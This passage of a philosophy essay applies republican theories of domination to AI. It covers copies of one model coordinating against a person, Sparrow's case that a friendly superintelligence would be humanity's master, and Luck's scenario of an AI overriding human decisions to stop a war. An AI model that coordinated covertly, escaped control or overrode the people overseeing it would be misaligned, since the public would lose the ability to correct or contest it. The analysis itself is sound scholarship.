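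Ana's yearly risk is two hundred times Ben's. If the years are independent, Ana's chance of at least one refusal in fifty years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, and Ben's chance of at least one block is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Anyone who judges freedom by the probability of interference alone will say that Ben is much freer.

Carter and Kramer needn't say so, because they count combinations of options over time, and a long block closes more of them than a short one. A crude stand-in for their measure is the time each person can expect to spend without payments. If Ana's appeals always succeed after a month, her expected loss is 0.02 × 1 month, or about 15 hours a year. If Ben's block also lasted a month, his expected loss would be about four minutes a year. But if it lasted forty years, his expected loss would be 0.0001 × 480 months, or about 35 hours for each year of risk, so he would be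 less free than Ana. The ranking reverses once Ben's block lasts more than 200 months, or nearly seventeen years.

Republicans would begin with a different test, which Simpson reports and which the philosopher Niko Kolodny, one of their critics, formulated on their behalf. We suppose that the powerful agent wants to shut the person out, hold everything else fixed, including what everyone else wants, and check whether the agent succeeds. Say the tribunal would block 95 out of every 100 attempts by the office to cut Ana off for good. Nothing would block an attempt by the AI to cut off Ben.

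| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a refusal or block | 2% | 0.01% |
| Expected loss if his block lasts a month | 15 hours | 4 minutes |
| Expected loss if his block lasts forty years | 15 hours | 35 hours |
| Chance that a determined attempt to cut the person off would succeed | 5% | 100% |

So republicans rank Ana as freer, provided she also has a fair share of influence over the rules the tribunal applies. They would do so even if Ben's yearly risk were a thousand times smaller, since that risk mostly depends on what the AI is likely to want. Carter and Kramer would then reverse the ranking, because Ben's expected loss would fall to about two minutes a year even if a block lasted forty years.

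Ben can't inspect the AI's motives, so he has to rely on someone's estimate for the 0.01%. Suppose he is 96% confident in that estimate and thinks there is a 4% chance that the AI would block half the residents in a given year. His risk is then 0.96 × 0.0001 + 0.04 × 0.5, or about 2%, the same as Ana's. This modest doubt about the AI removes Ben's whole advantage, and he still has no way to appeal. A supporter of non-interference therefore has a good reason to want a tribunal for Ben, even without accepting Pettit's claims about power.

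Moen makes a similar argument about laws in general. Reliable enforcement of people's rights makes interference less likely and lets people look one another in the eye, as Pettit's test requires. In practice, the two standards often require the same institutions. They require different ones if republicans demand protection that depends even less on other people's preferences, because this takes more rules, which close off some courses of action.

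### A power that exists and a power that might

Kolodny calls the republican position "possibilism". As Pettit quotes him, republicans hold that someone who can encroach on you dominates you "no matter how the alien will might be disposed to restrain itself". Kolodny takes this to be a complaint about a counterfactual world in which the other person treats you badly, and he thinks people have more reason to care about what happens in the actual one. He would replace non-domination with an ideal of not ranking below anyone.

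Pettit replied in 2026 by distinguishing two senses of "possible". It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with someone, given the power it has now, or it may be possible *that* an agent with such power will emerge later. A person is under someone's power only in the first case. In the second, they might be in future, and should worry about that in proportion to how probable it is.

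Suppose people in a town next to the imagined city open their doors with ordinary keys and pay in cash, but their council might someday buy a copy of the city's AI. Each townsperson has a 0.01% chance per year of being locked out by such a copy, the same as a city resident's chance of being locked out by the AI there. Pettit would say that people in both places have a reason for concern based on probability, and that people in the city have a second reason, based on the AI's power, that stays the same however unlikely the AI is to act. Carter and Kramer would see no difference between the two places if the lockouts were equally long and closed the same options.

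Pettit's distinction answers the charge that republicans care only about other possible worlds. A glass is fragile today even if nobody ever drops it, and an AI that controls every lock in a city has that control today. Kolodny concedes that power over someone depends partly on what one *can* do to them. He argues that it would follow from this that any group of people who might band together dominates everybody. But that argument treats possible groups as existing agents, which Pettit refuses to do.

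The distinction doesn't settle the argument with Kramer, though, because what the AI would do is as much a fact about the actual AI as what it could do. If Pettit can cite its capacity to interfere, Kramer can cite its settled disposition to leave people alone and ask why only the capacity should affect their freedom. Pettit would answer that the disposition belongs to the AI, so the residents still rely on its will. That answer is consistent, but it repeats the claim that relying on someone's will is a way of being unfree, which Kramer rejects.

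### Less freedom, or freedom worth less

Boccacci proposes a compromise in which domination can lower the value of people's freedom without reducing its amount. One of his reasons concerns planning. A slave can have lunch now and coffee later, or the reverse. Lunch first is worth 20 units to her (5 for the lunch and 15 for the coffee), and coffee first is worth 17 (7 for the coffee and 10 for the lunch). But her master may call her away in between, so she may take the coffee first to be safe. With these numbers, that makes sense only if she thinks the chance of being called away is above 60%, since 7 + 10*q* is greater than 5 + 15*q* only if *q*, the chance that she isn't called away, is below 0.4. Ben has no reason to rearrange his life over a risk of 0.01%, so this kind of harm depends on probability as well.

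Boccacci's argument from status doesn't depend on whether anyone is likely to use their power. He thinks that the basic liberties are valuable partly because they help make someone a free citizen, and that nobody is a free citizen while another agent holds arbitrary power over them. If Ben is under such power and Ana isn't, he may be able to do everything she can, but only because the power holder allows it, so he lacks that status. Boccacci offers liberals this way to account for domination without giving up their definition of freedom. A republican could fairly reply that he has conceded nearly everything except how to define the word, because he agrees that power can damage something important about people's freedom even when there is no chance that anyone will use it.

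Carter and Kramer accept Pettit's claims about giving up a wish and about flattery, so those parts of his argument against Berlin stand. His premise that flattery would free people if only interference made them less free is not true in general, because the flatterer still can't act without flattering. Pettit's conclusion about unused power therefore has to rest directly on the judgement that people who act by someone's permission lack some freedom even when the permission is certain. The example of the kindly slaveholder supports that judgement, and the example of the giant in the hills counts against it. The city's AI resembles the slaveholder in that the residents need its approval every day for things they can't do without. It is therefore reasonable to say that they have lost something, though Boccacci's account of the loss as one of status fits the examples about as well as Pettit's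 does.

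## Whether anyone can be free of domination

If the city's residents lose something because an AI could shut any door, they may lose the same thing because any dozen of them could drag a thirteenth off a tram. Whatever someone wants to do, some group of other people could stop them. Dowding (2011), in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem*, calls this the coalition problem. If the power to interfere is enough for domination, then everyone is always dominated, and republicans who complain about a slaveholder or an AI are complaining about an unavoidable part of social life, which is hardly an injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the current name for this kind of difficulty, "cheap domination".

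Pettit first answered that only actual coalitions dominate anyone. With Christian List, he held that a group dominates only if it is organised, as a company is, to form shared aims and act on them. Dowding objects that this makes domination depend on people's dispositions and what they expect of one another, so republicans can no longer define it by institutions alone.

### Three masters and a slave

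Simpson gave the problem its best-known form. A slave has three masters. None of them is strong enough to interfere with him alone, but any two could do it together. In the first case, one master is ready to attack, and the other two are kind and refuse to join her. Simpson thinks that each of the kind masters dominates the slave, because the attack would go ahead if either changed her mind. In the second case, all three are kind, so an attack would require two of them to change their minds. Simpson argues that the three still dominate the slave jointly.

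He takes his reasons from Pettit. The slave would still be wise to flatter his masters, and only their kindness keeps them from interfering with him. Pettit counts such a slave as unfree under one master, so it is hard to see why he should judge differently when there are three.

Simpson adds a more realistic example. In parts of rural India, mobs have within living memory lynched Dalits, whom the caste system ranks lowest, for drawing water from a well that higher castes also use. Suppose a Dalit man at such a well is strong enough to fight off any single attacker, and every villager has come to reject caste. He draws his water without thinking about danger. But only the villagers' own convictions stop them from attacking him together, so Simpson argues that he is unfree by Pettit's standard. By the same standard, kings and generals are also unfree, as everyone in a community of saints would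 be.

A republican could insist that domination always involves a single will. The test that ranked Ana above Ben fits this view because it changes only one agent's wishes, and by that test none of the three kind masters dominates. Simpson replies that the test also misses powers that plainly exist. Holidaymakers on a beach have the power to rescue a drowning swimmer by forming a human chain, even before they link arms, though none of them could do it alone. Simpson therefore proposes testing whether a group would succeed in interfering if all its members wanted to do so together. By this second test, the three masters have the power to interfere, and so does almost any crowd.

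Republicans can't reject the second test, because they need the people to have a power of this kind. In Pettit's theory, the state protects citizens from one another, and the citizens together restrain the state, in the last resort by revolution. No citizen can make a revolution alone, and citizens are a loose group, not organised like a company. If loose groups have powers, the citizens who can restrain the state can also gang up on any one of them. If they don't, nobody can restrain the state, and it dominates everybody. Simpson concludes that republican freedom is impossible either way.

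### Who would join in

Lovett and Pettit reply that Simpson treats very different groups alike. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening, past the homes of many people, any two of whom could together attack her successfully. Suppose two of these neighbours each want to. They can't act together until each knows that the other wants to, each knows that the other knows, and both can see a way to do it, such as a place to meet. In a healthy society, asking a neighbour to help with an assault is risky, so the two will probably never find each other.

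On this view, a group dominates if it lacks only the wish to interfere. Lovett and Pettit call such a group a capable team. Lovett later calls it a latent team, meaning people who have already solved the problem of coordinating or are just about to.

Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, put the idea into a game. Two people can stop a third from doing something, but only if both take part. Success is worth *v* to each of them, and taking part costs each of them *c*. With *v* = 3 and *c* = 1, each player's payoffs are:

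| | The other player joins | The other player stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 2 | −1 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

There are two stable patterns: both players join if each expects the other to, and both stay out if each is sure the other will, however much they want to succeed. Ingham and Lovett hold that a group has a power only if its members would act together once each of them cared enough, so the pair has the power in the first pattern and lacks it in the second. If a player is unsure and thinks the other will join with probability *p*, joining brings *pv* − *c* on average, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *c*/*v*, which is one in three here.

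Lovett and Pettit's example of a latent team is the white customers of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. When a Black customer comes in for a coffee, they all know that if one of them tells him to get out, nobody will object, and that if he refuses, the rest will help to throw him out. They dominate him even if they let him finish his coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the contrasting example of a professor in front of a class. The students could chase the professor out of the room, and every one of them may want to, but a student who charged the lectern would have no reason to think that anyone would follow. The students do dominate the professor if they have agreed to drive the professor off campus after one more surprise quiz.

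Simpson's village could be like the café or like the classroom, because he describes what the villagers believe about caste but not what they believe about one another. Ingham and Lovett consider both possibilities. If everyone thinks that everyone else has rejected caste, a villager who privately went back to the old view would expect no help and would do nothing, so the villagers have no power to attack together. But if people in the region are known to enforce caste norms together, the man at the well is dominated even if the villagers around him that day happen to have given up those norms.

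The same reasoning answers the dilemma. Citizens of a working democracy can count on one another's support against a government that abuses its office, because civic groups and memories of earlier protests guide them. Someone who tried to raise a crowd against a random neighbour could expect those citizens to oppose him. Pettit compares them with drivers, who avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no shared plan for attacking cyclists.

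Niko Kolodny has objected that the people needn't attack anyone themselves, because they could stop restraining the state and let it attack instead. Pettit answers that a plan for restraining the state doesn't give people a plan for jointly ceasing to restrain it. That may show that the people don't dominate anyone, but it won't help an unpopular minority much. Millions of citizens can stay at home without any plan, and then the state dominates the minority. Lovett and Pettit themselves accept that popular control may fail where citizens are intimidated or indifferent.

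### How much depends on virtue

Simpson's conclusion is more hopeful than his title suggests. No institution can guarantee that people will never gang up on someone, so he thinks that anyone's freedom depends on the civic virtue of others. By this he means at least that sympathy or moral commitment keeps enough of them from doing wrong. He concludes that republicans should stop insisting that only outside checks on the powerful protect freedom. Lovett and Pettit reject this, holding that self-restraint never removes domination. Simpson replied in *Freedom and Trust* (2019).

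Lovett and Pettit refute the claim that everyone is always dominated. The jogger's neighbours have no joint power over her until they can count on each other. *Does domination require unequal power?* gives republicans a further reason to accept this. MacRae argues there that if people of equal power could dominate one another, domination would not have to involve servitude or a lower status, so it would no longer be a good name for what is wrong between a kindly master and his slave.

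Lovett and Pettit's treatment of the three masters is less convincing. The masters could reach an understanding in one conversation. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave may have good reason to fear and defer to them, but say that until the masters reach that understanding, he faces only probable future domination. Yet he has to flatter them now, which is what Pettit objects to. Ingham and Lovett's test seems to give a better answer. It implies that the masters already have the power, because if they cared enough, they would have the conversation and then act.

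The republican reply also depends more on virtue than Lovett and Pettit admit. In the village that has rejected caste, any single would-be attacker faces an outside check because nobody would help him, but that check depends on the other villagers' convictions and on his knowing about them. Simpson is right that the Dalit's safety rests on what his neighbours are like, and Dowding is right that institutions alone aren't enough to secure it. Ingham and Lovett come close to agreeing, since they call civic virtue central to the republican project and expect citizens to do their part when officials abuse their power.

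This concession doesn't apply to a master who can act alone, because no one can stop him by refusing to help. The AI that controls every door in the city is in the same position.

Some republicans avoid the coalition problem in another way. *Systemic domination, social institutions and the coalition problem* (Sandven 2020) argues for a systemic conception of domination, and *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi 2025) uses Gädeke's account to answer some of Kolodny's objections. On Gädeke's account, the café customers dominate because the norms of a whole society support them. This explains why there are so many cafés like that one, which studying what a few customers know about each other would not explain.

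Even without groups, the standard would be impossible to meet if every conceivable wish counted. Ingham and Lovett imagine a flatmate so determined to keep a friend indoors that no law would stop him, even one that threatened a long prison sentence. They propose to ignore a possible wish if little would change once it became common knowledge that the person doesn't have it. The flatmate's wish can be ignored because flatmates already behave as if nobody had such wishes. A wife may be certain that her husband will never use his legal power to forbid her to work, but employers who are less certain won't try to recruit her. If common knowledge of his intentions would change what they do, his power still dominates her.

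The proposal has the awkward result that whether the AI dominates the city's residents depends on how much they trust it. If they would criticise the trams more freely once everyone knew that the AI would never retaliate, its power dominates them. If they already trust it so completely that they would change nothing, it does not, even though nobody can overrule it. By the same test, a slaveholder would not dominate his slaves if everyone took his kindness for granted.

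### The people who can stop the AI

Simpson asks in passing whether something without a will could protect people from each other, so that their safety would not depend on anyone's permission. Social disapproval is too weak to stop a murderer, and people have to impose penalties. He allows that "perhaps machines may become sources of unintentional protection". An ordinary lock protects people in this way, but if the city's AI decides for itself which doors to open, its protection is not unintentional and someone has to be able to stop it.

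Suppose nine residents hold keys, and any five can overrule the AI. If the keys let them give it any order, five keyholders can have it lock out a neighbour they dislike. They know each other and have a procedure for acting together, so by Lovett and Pettit's standard they dominate everyone else in the city. It would be different if the keys could only reopen doors the AI had shut. Pettit distinguishes groups that can plan for whatever comes up from groups that have only a few ready-made plans. These keyholders would be the second kind, and they would have no plan for shutting anyone out.

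Kolodny's objection has more force here than against a whole people. If the AI locks someone out, five of the nine keyholders can keep that person out by refusing to help, because only four are left, and a group of nine can easily arrange this. In general, if *k* of *n* keyholders must agree to reopen a door, then *n* − *k* + 1 of them can keep it shut. If any one keyholder could reopen it, all nine would have to refuse to keep it shut. A switch that turns the whole AI off is harder to use against one resident, but where everybody's wages and clinics depend on the AI, whoever holds the switch can threaten the entire city. So Simpson's dilemma can be avoided with AI, but a power to stop the system can easily include a power over individuals.

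### A thousand copies of one model

The city might try to avoid having one doorkeeper by dividing the work among a thousand copies of the same AI model. A resident refused by one copy could go to another, and would be shut out only if nearly all of them refused her. A thousand human clerks would protect her well in this arrangement, because a clerk with a grudge couldn't count on the others to refuse her too, and would take a risk by asking them to.

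Lovett, Pettit and Ingham developed their theory for people, and this paragraph extends it to copies of an AI. A copy can estimate what the other copies would do by considering what it would do itself. If something in their shared training turned them all against a resident, each could infer that the others had turned against her too, and each would probably think of the same plan. They could then meet Lovett and Pettit's conditions without exchanging messages. The copies would be a latent team even though none had agreed to anything and none currently wished her harm.

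Copies that can predict one another might still not act together. In Ingham and Lovett's game, two players who are both sure that the other will stay out predict each other perfectly, and neither joins. But if each copy reasoned that the others would choose whatever it chose, it could ignore the cases in which only one player joins. It would then compare 2 if everyone joins with 0 if nobody does, and would join whenever *v* is greater than *c*. Decision theorists disagree about whether it is rational to reason like this when one's own choice doesn't cause the others. Whether the copies dominate the resident may therefore depend on how the model reasons about its copies.

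It also depends on what the copies have in common. They may have different instructions and conversations, and a copy that became hostile to someone in one conversation would have no reason to expect help from the others. A training flaw or a message that reached all of them would be much more dangerous. A copy that didn't know the other counters were run by copies of itself would not meet the awareness condition.

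Ingham and Lovett point out that laws against price-fixing protect consumers by keeping firms from solving their coordination problem. A ban on communication between the copies would protect the resident less, because they might coordinate without communicating. To give her the protection that a thousand clerks would, the city would need systems that can't count on one another to join in, and copies of one model are poorly suited to this.

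## The argument that a friendly superintelligence would still be a master

A superintelligence would be harder to guard against than a thousand copies of an ordinary model, because it might be able to overpower everyone without help. Much of the writing on this danger is about how to make a superintelligence care about human interests, which is known as the Friendly AI problem. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that solving this problem would still leave humanity with a master.

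### Pets with kind owners

In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, on what might happen after computers took control. He said people would survive at the computers' sufferance, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Not everyone finds this alarming. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said in 2015 that people want to be the family pet and have everything taken care of.

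Sparrow thinks it would be a disaster, however kind the owners. Drawing on Pettit, he argues roughly as follows:

1. AI research may produce a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in almost any human choice, and could outwit any human attempt to limit its power.
3. So if it is friendly, the only thing that keeps it from harming people is that it doesn't want to.
4. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices and they can't stop it, whatever it wants.
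5. So even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people.
6. People are not free if another agent dominates them.
7. People should want to be free.
8. So if AI research really might lead to superintelligence, concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt it.

Sparrow assumes the first step for the sake of argument, and said in 2023 that he struggled to form an opinion on it. That step is harder to set aside now. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasters' timelines have shortened quickly in recent years, and many people now expect AI to match the most competent humans within a decade, with superintelligence perhaps soon after.

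Sparrow takes the second step from the people he is criticising. They worry about whether a superintelligence would be friendly because they expect nobody could stop it if it weren't. Someone who thinks people could keep control of it has an answer to Sparrow, but also has less need to solve the Friendly AI problem.

Part of the argument's appeal comes from the word "pet". Owners decide what a dog eats, when it goes out and whether it has puppies, so a dog is unfree by the standard of non-interference too. A friendly superintelligence might make no such decisions for people. If it left them alone entirely, it would be more like Kramer's giant in the hills than like a dog owner. Luck retells a better image of unused power from Pettit, in which a rider lets a horse go wherever it pleases but keeps it bridled.

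It is also unclear whether a pet's life is bad because pets are unfree or because they rank below their owners. Sparrow doesn't separate the two, since he holds that freedom requires a certain kind of equality. Kolodny would object mainly to the difference in rank. But Pettit reports that Kolodny's ideal also includes having no other individual as master, so both Kolodny and Pettit could object to Minsky's future. The distinction would matter if people could overrule or switch off a superintelligence whenever they liked. On Pettit's view they would be free, however clever it was. Someone who minds being outclassed might still object, because the superintelligence would still be more capable than people.

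### Power that is "hostage to reason"

One objection to Sparrow's fourth step is that a friendly superintelligence would interfere with people only when it was good for them. Under Pettit's early definition of domination, which relied on people's interests, such a system might not dominate anyone. Sparrow replies that a dictator who acts only in people's interests is still a dictator, and that people under such power are free only if they could resist it.

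He says that legitimate power must be "hostage to reason". The power-holder must listen to people and justify its actions in terms they accept. People who remain unconvinced must also be able to stop the power-holder, in the last resort by overthrowing the government. If, for example, the city's AI explains why it wants to close a tram line and the residents vote against it, the AI's power is hostage to reason only if the vote prevents the closure. If the AI drops the plan but could have gone ahead, it has only consulted the residents.

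Sparrow considers a superintelligence that asks people what they want and then works out the best way to achieve it, an idea he takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He agrees that people can often use AI as a tool in this way. But a system clever enough to defeat every attempt to limit its power would keep asking only as long as it wanted to.

Citizens can't easily overthrow a modern state, so a critic could say that Sparrow sets the bar too high. But a state needs soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, and can do little if enough of them refuse to cooperate. A superintelligence that ran its own factories might not need anyone. It is an open question how people could contest the decisions of a system so much more capable than they are, and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) notes that Pettit's framework was not designed to answer it.

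Sparrow also applies Pettit's eyeball test. He says that an AI is unlikely to have eyeballs, and that looking into its security cameras would not reassure people that it saw them as equals. He expects people to pander to it, as dogs and cats do to their owners, and to struggle to make plans while worrying about how it will respond.

This is the weakest part of Sparrow's case. He says people can't have a relationship of equals with a superintelligence because they won't be its equals. But Pettit's test allows great inequality in wealth, and presumably in intelligence too. Pandering also makes sense only if it might change how the AI treats people, and a reliably friendly AI would look after even those who were rude to it. The incentive to pander therefore comes from doubt about whether the AI is friendly, and Sparrow's argument was supposed to hold without that doubt.

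### Whether to want a good God

In Luck's short version of Sparrow's argument, people should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them, and therefore should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. Luck then makes the same argument with God in place of the superintelligence.

Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne argues that such a being must also be perfectly good, because it would know which actions are best and no irrational influence would keep it from choosing them. Luck's argument requires only a God with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the friendly superintelligence. It applies even to a God who could intervene in the world but never does.

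Sparrow's reasons apply to God at least as well as to an AI. God would interfere only out of goodness, but so would a benevolent dictator. God might consult people before flooding the world, but if they weren't persuaded, they couldn't remove God from power. No one could look God in the eye as an equal, either. So by Sparrow's reasoning, people should want there to be no God. Luck says that a "pro-theist", someone who wants God to exist whether or not they believe God does, has to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

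He makes the same argument about an alien civilisation that is advanced enough to interfere in human choices, but so benevolent and intelligent that it would do so only when interfering was right. He finds it suspect to wish that no such civilisation existed. This version has the advantage of not depending on anyone's attitude to religion.

Luck also cites a passage where Pettit wonders whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the republic he recommends. Luck suggests that Pettit may therefore be less hostile to a ruling superintelligence than Sparrow is. The passage is weak evidence for this, as Luck partly admits. Pettit was worried that human beings might not be good enough to make his institutions work, but that worry does not justify a ruler whom no institution could restrain.

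The comparison with God challenges only people who wish for God and would be reluctant to give up that wish. It also overlooks that people can decide whether to build a superintelligence but not whether God exists. Someone can be glad that a benevolent civilisation exists far away and still vote against creating one next door. Luck's God is also good by definition, while an AI would be friendly only if its designers had made it so, and they might be wrong about whether they had.

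### Job's complaint

In *Divine domination* (2025), an article about the Book of Job, Toni Alimi argues that if God is as classical theism describes, then God dominates human beings, and their relationship is unjust because domination is unjust. Alimi presents this as a problem for believers to solve, not as proof that they are wrong.

In the story, God lets Satan kill Job's children, destroy his property and cover him in sores because of a bet that Job knows nothing about. Job complains that his accuser is also his judge and that there is no higher court. Alimi adds that people have sometimes escaped human masters by running away or rebelling, as slaves did in Haiti, but that nobody can get away from a God who is everywhere.

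In Alimi's view, benefits don't remove the injustice of having a master. Suppose a slaveholder in the American South finds an abandoned Black child in the woods and takes her in as a slave. He is gentle, and he knows that any other available master would be crueller and that freeing her would put her at risk of capture. This may be the best life she can reasonably hope for, but her enslavement is still unjust. So arguing that a friendly superintelligence would cure diseases and end poverty doesn't answer the complaint that it would be a master.

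Alimi also argues that God's goodness can make the domination worse. Someone convinced that God is perfectly good can't in good conscience accuse God of injustice, and so loses one of the few ways to resist. The same could happen with an AI that everyone believed to be friendly. The better its reputation, the less anyone would listen to complaints about it. If it refused a resident a place in a clinic, her neighbours would assume it had a good reason, and she might too.

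Alimi thinks that if God can't create human beings without dominating them, creating them was at best morally tragic, meaning that even if it was right on balance, it brought an injustice into the world. With a superintelligence, the creators would be the ones dominated. Building one is also easier to object to than God's creation of human beings, because people will still exist if they don't build it, whereas without creation there would have been no human beings to enjoy anything.

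### An AI that can stop a war

Luck's own reply for the pro-theist is to deny that people should want to be completely free. He describes two futures. In the first, humanity develops a friendly superintelligence that can't act against human interests. People use it to create technologies that transform them and, despite the AI's efforts, make them decadent. Afraid of losing their luxuries, they decide to strike first at any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. In time they destroy or dominate all other sentient life.

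The second future is the same up to the planned attack, but the AI can act against human interests when appropriate, and it prevents the attack. Luck thinks this future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity. He concludes that people should want to be optimally free, not maximally free. Being optimally free means being as free as possible while leaving room for a dominator that would interfere only if it was right to do so.

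Luck accepts that the AI in the second future dominates people, and rejects only the premise that they should want to be free without qualification. If he is right, the benefits of living under such an AI can outweigh the loss of freedom. But he also says that if a friendly superintelligence would be bad, the loss of freedom would not be the reason, provided the right kind of agent had caused the loss. That doesn't follow, because the loss can still be bad when the benefits outweigh it.

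A republican could prefer the second future without giving up the seventh step, because the aliens' freedom counts too. Destroying one's neighbours is not a basic liberty, since not everyone can exercise it at once. Laws ordinarily stop people from doing it, and on Pettit's view people remain free under laws they control.

The first future is also a poor example of human freedom, because it contains a master just as the second does. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that a very powerful AI that fully pursued human goals would give whichever humans controlled it far more power than any present technology does, and that plausibly no human can be trusted with that much. In Luck's story "we" decide to attack, but somebody would have to give the order, and those who opposed the war would be at the mercy of whoever could give it.

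Luck leaves out a third future, in which people tell the AI in advance never to help or allow an attack on another civilisation, like the drinker who hands over the key to the alcohol cabinet. If they can cancel the instruction, they will do so once they become corrupt, and if they can't, they no longer control the AI. The AI would also have to be stronger than a united humanity, so it could do much more to people than stop a war.

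The same difficulty arises within the city. Suppose most residents vote to shut a hated minority out of the clinics, and the AI refuses. If the majority can overrule the AI, the minority loses its medical care, but if nobody can, the minority keeps its care and everyone is subject to the AI. Constitutions deal with this by making some rights slow and difficult to repeal. A ten-year delay before the AI had to obey such a vote would protect the minority from a brief surge of hatred, though not from the slow corruption that Luck imagines. He has found a real limit to the republican standard, because if people as a whole must be able to control every power over them, no power can reliably stop them from doing wrong together.

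### Parents and children

Luck also appeals to parents' domination of their children. In *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* (Gheaus 2020), the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that children can't be raised well without some domination. Parents have to make many decisions about their children's lives, often with no time to weigh whose interests come first. They also need privacy, because constant monitoring would destroy intimacy. This discretion and privacy give them some power to act against their children's interests with impunity. Removing all of that power would deprive children of the care and closeness they need. So Gheaus thinks children have an interest in being raised by people who hold some dominating power, though not in the use of that power.

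Luck concludes from this that domination is sometimes permissible. But Gheaus calls even justified domination regrettable, and most of her article is about how to reduce it. She objects above all to parents' monopoly of care, their right to stop other adults from forming close relationships with their child. She proposes compulsory day care and a secular form of godparenting, so that a child whose parents fail her can turn to another adult whom the parents can't simply send away. A single superintelligence that provided for everyone would be the kind of monopoly she wants to end. Anyone who accepts her argument would at least have to call for several independent providers that couldn't shut one another out.

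Gheaus argues that children, unlike adults, lack the moral authority to decide how others may use power over them, so she judges that power by whether it tracks their interests and not by whether they control it. She thinks adults accept some domination too, since people who love someone give that person power to hurt them. But adults can leave such relationships, which makes the domination less objectionable, whereas nobody could leave a world run by a superintelligence.

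Luck agrees that the benevolent domination of children may be permissible where that of adults is not. He mentions that someone could argue that humans, like children, are too immature to govern themselves, but says he is not making that argument. It would be a bad argument, because a toddler can't run her own life without abilities that most adults have, and adults would still have those abilities after a superintelligence arrived. Greater intelligence doesn't by itself give anyone the right to run another person's life. Alimi makes a similar point with an example adapted from H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, in which humanity has split into two species, one noble and intelligent and the other vicious and dull. It would still be unjust for the superior species to enslave the other.

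Parental power is also supposed to shrink. Gheaus says parents must use it in a way that lets children gradually make more choices for themselves. Luck's idea of optimal freedom doesn't require the AI's power over people to shrink, and if the AI kept improving, the gap between it and people would grow.

### Who decides that interference is right

An optimal dominator interferes only when it is right to, and Luck admits that this can be hard to judge. He thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, because the parent's freedom matters more, but right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette. The cases in between are difficult, but Luck expects a superintelligence to judge much more clearly than people do where the line falls.

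Even if the AI in Luck's second future is preventing an atrocity, people on Earth would have to take its word for that. They would see only that the spaceships won't launch. A superintelligence that wanted to keep humanity weak could ground the ships and give the same explanation. People could tell the two apart only by checking the AI's reasons, and they may be unable to do that with an AI so much more intelligent than they are.

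Knowing that the AI was friendly wouldn't tell the city's residents much about what it would do. Alimi describes a parent with two young children, Jack and Diane, who both have a claim to something they can't share. Diane, who is stronger, grabs it, and the parent takes it from her and gives it to Jack. The parent loves Diane and still acts against her interests. An AI that cared about every resident might likewise give one patient's hospital bed to another. Even if it was right, the first patient would have no way of making it reconsider. Pettit would still call this domination, because the AI would be imposing its own interpretation of people's interests and treating their interpretation as inferior.

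Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) reply directly to Luck in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*. They call his approach highly problematic if people understand how the superintelligence works, and even more problematic if they don't. The grounded spaceships illustrate the problem with not understanding it. But even people who knew exactly when it would interfere could disagree about whether it should. In the end, Luck himself isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

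### How strong a reason to stop

Luck compares AI development to boarding a plane to explain why the friendly case matters. Passengers accept a small risk of dying in a crash because the flight will probably get them where they are going. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that ended with everyone getting off safely after a few traumatic days, they wouldn't board, however small the risk of a crash.

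A simple calculation shows what Sparrow would need for a conclusion that strong. Let *B* be the benefits of a friendly superintelligence, *L* the loss of freedom that comes with it, *D* the damage an unfriendly one would do, and *p* the probability that it turns out friendly. If not building it counts as zero, building it is worthwhile only if *p*(*B* − *L*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*. With invented values of 100 for *B* and 900 for *D*, the results are:

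| Loss of freedom (*L*) | Probability of friendliness needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | more than 90% |
| 50 | more than about 94.7% |
| 90 | more than about 98.9% |
| 100 or more | no probability is high enough |

The friendly future is like the hijacked plane only in the last row. In the other rows, the loss of freedom is a reason for more caution, but someone sufficiently sure of the AI's friendliness could still go ahead. Sparrow doesn't insist on the last row, since he allows that people may in some circumstances have reason enough that they should agree to become an AI's pets. He thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular, though, and that people should regard the prospect as a threat, not a promise. His argument therefore supports a strong reason to halt the research, as he says, but not an absolute ban.

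The calculation also depends on no other developer going ahead if one stops. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race between the United States and China might give the winner power over all other countries or, if the winner's AI escaped human control, might leave the AI in charge. Either result would be domination, so republicans have a reason to oppose the race even if they expect the winner to be kind. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on AI safety, alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race, but they don't call for a complete halt. They note that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

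Sparrow's reason to stop building superintelligence is strongest when countries can stop together, because if one country halts alone, its citizens may end up under a superintelligence that someone else built. A joint halt would need inspectors with power over laboratories in every country, and republicans would want checks on them too. But governments could dismiss an inspector who abused that power, an option that, on Sparrow's assumptions, nobody would have with a superintelligence.

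## Whether restraint built into an AI's motives is enough

If nobody could dismiss a superintelligence, people would have to rely on its motives. Its designers might train it so well to leave people's choices alone that it always did. That training would create an internal check, a limit that lies in the power-holder's own motives. An external check is a limit that others impose and that holds whatever the power-holder wants, such as a court's power to have a locked door opened. Republican thinkers learned to distrust internal checks by thinking about slaveholders and kings, whose characters nobody had designed. The designers of an AI can at least try to choose its character, which raises the question of whether a good enough character would leave people free.

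### Kindness, principle and phobia

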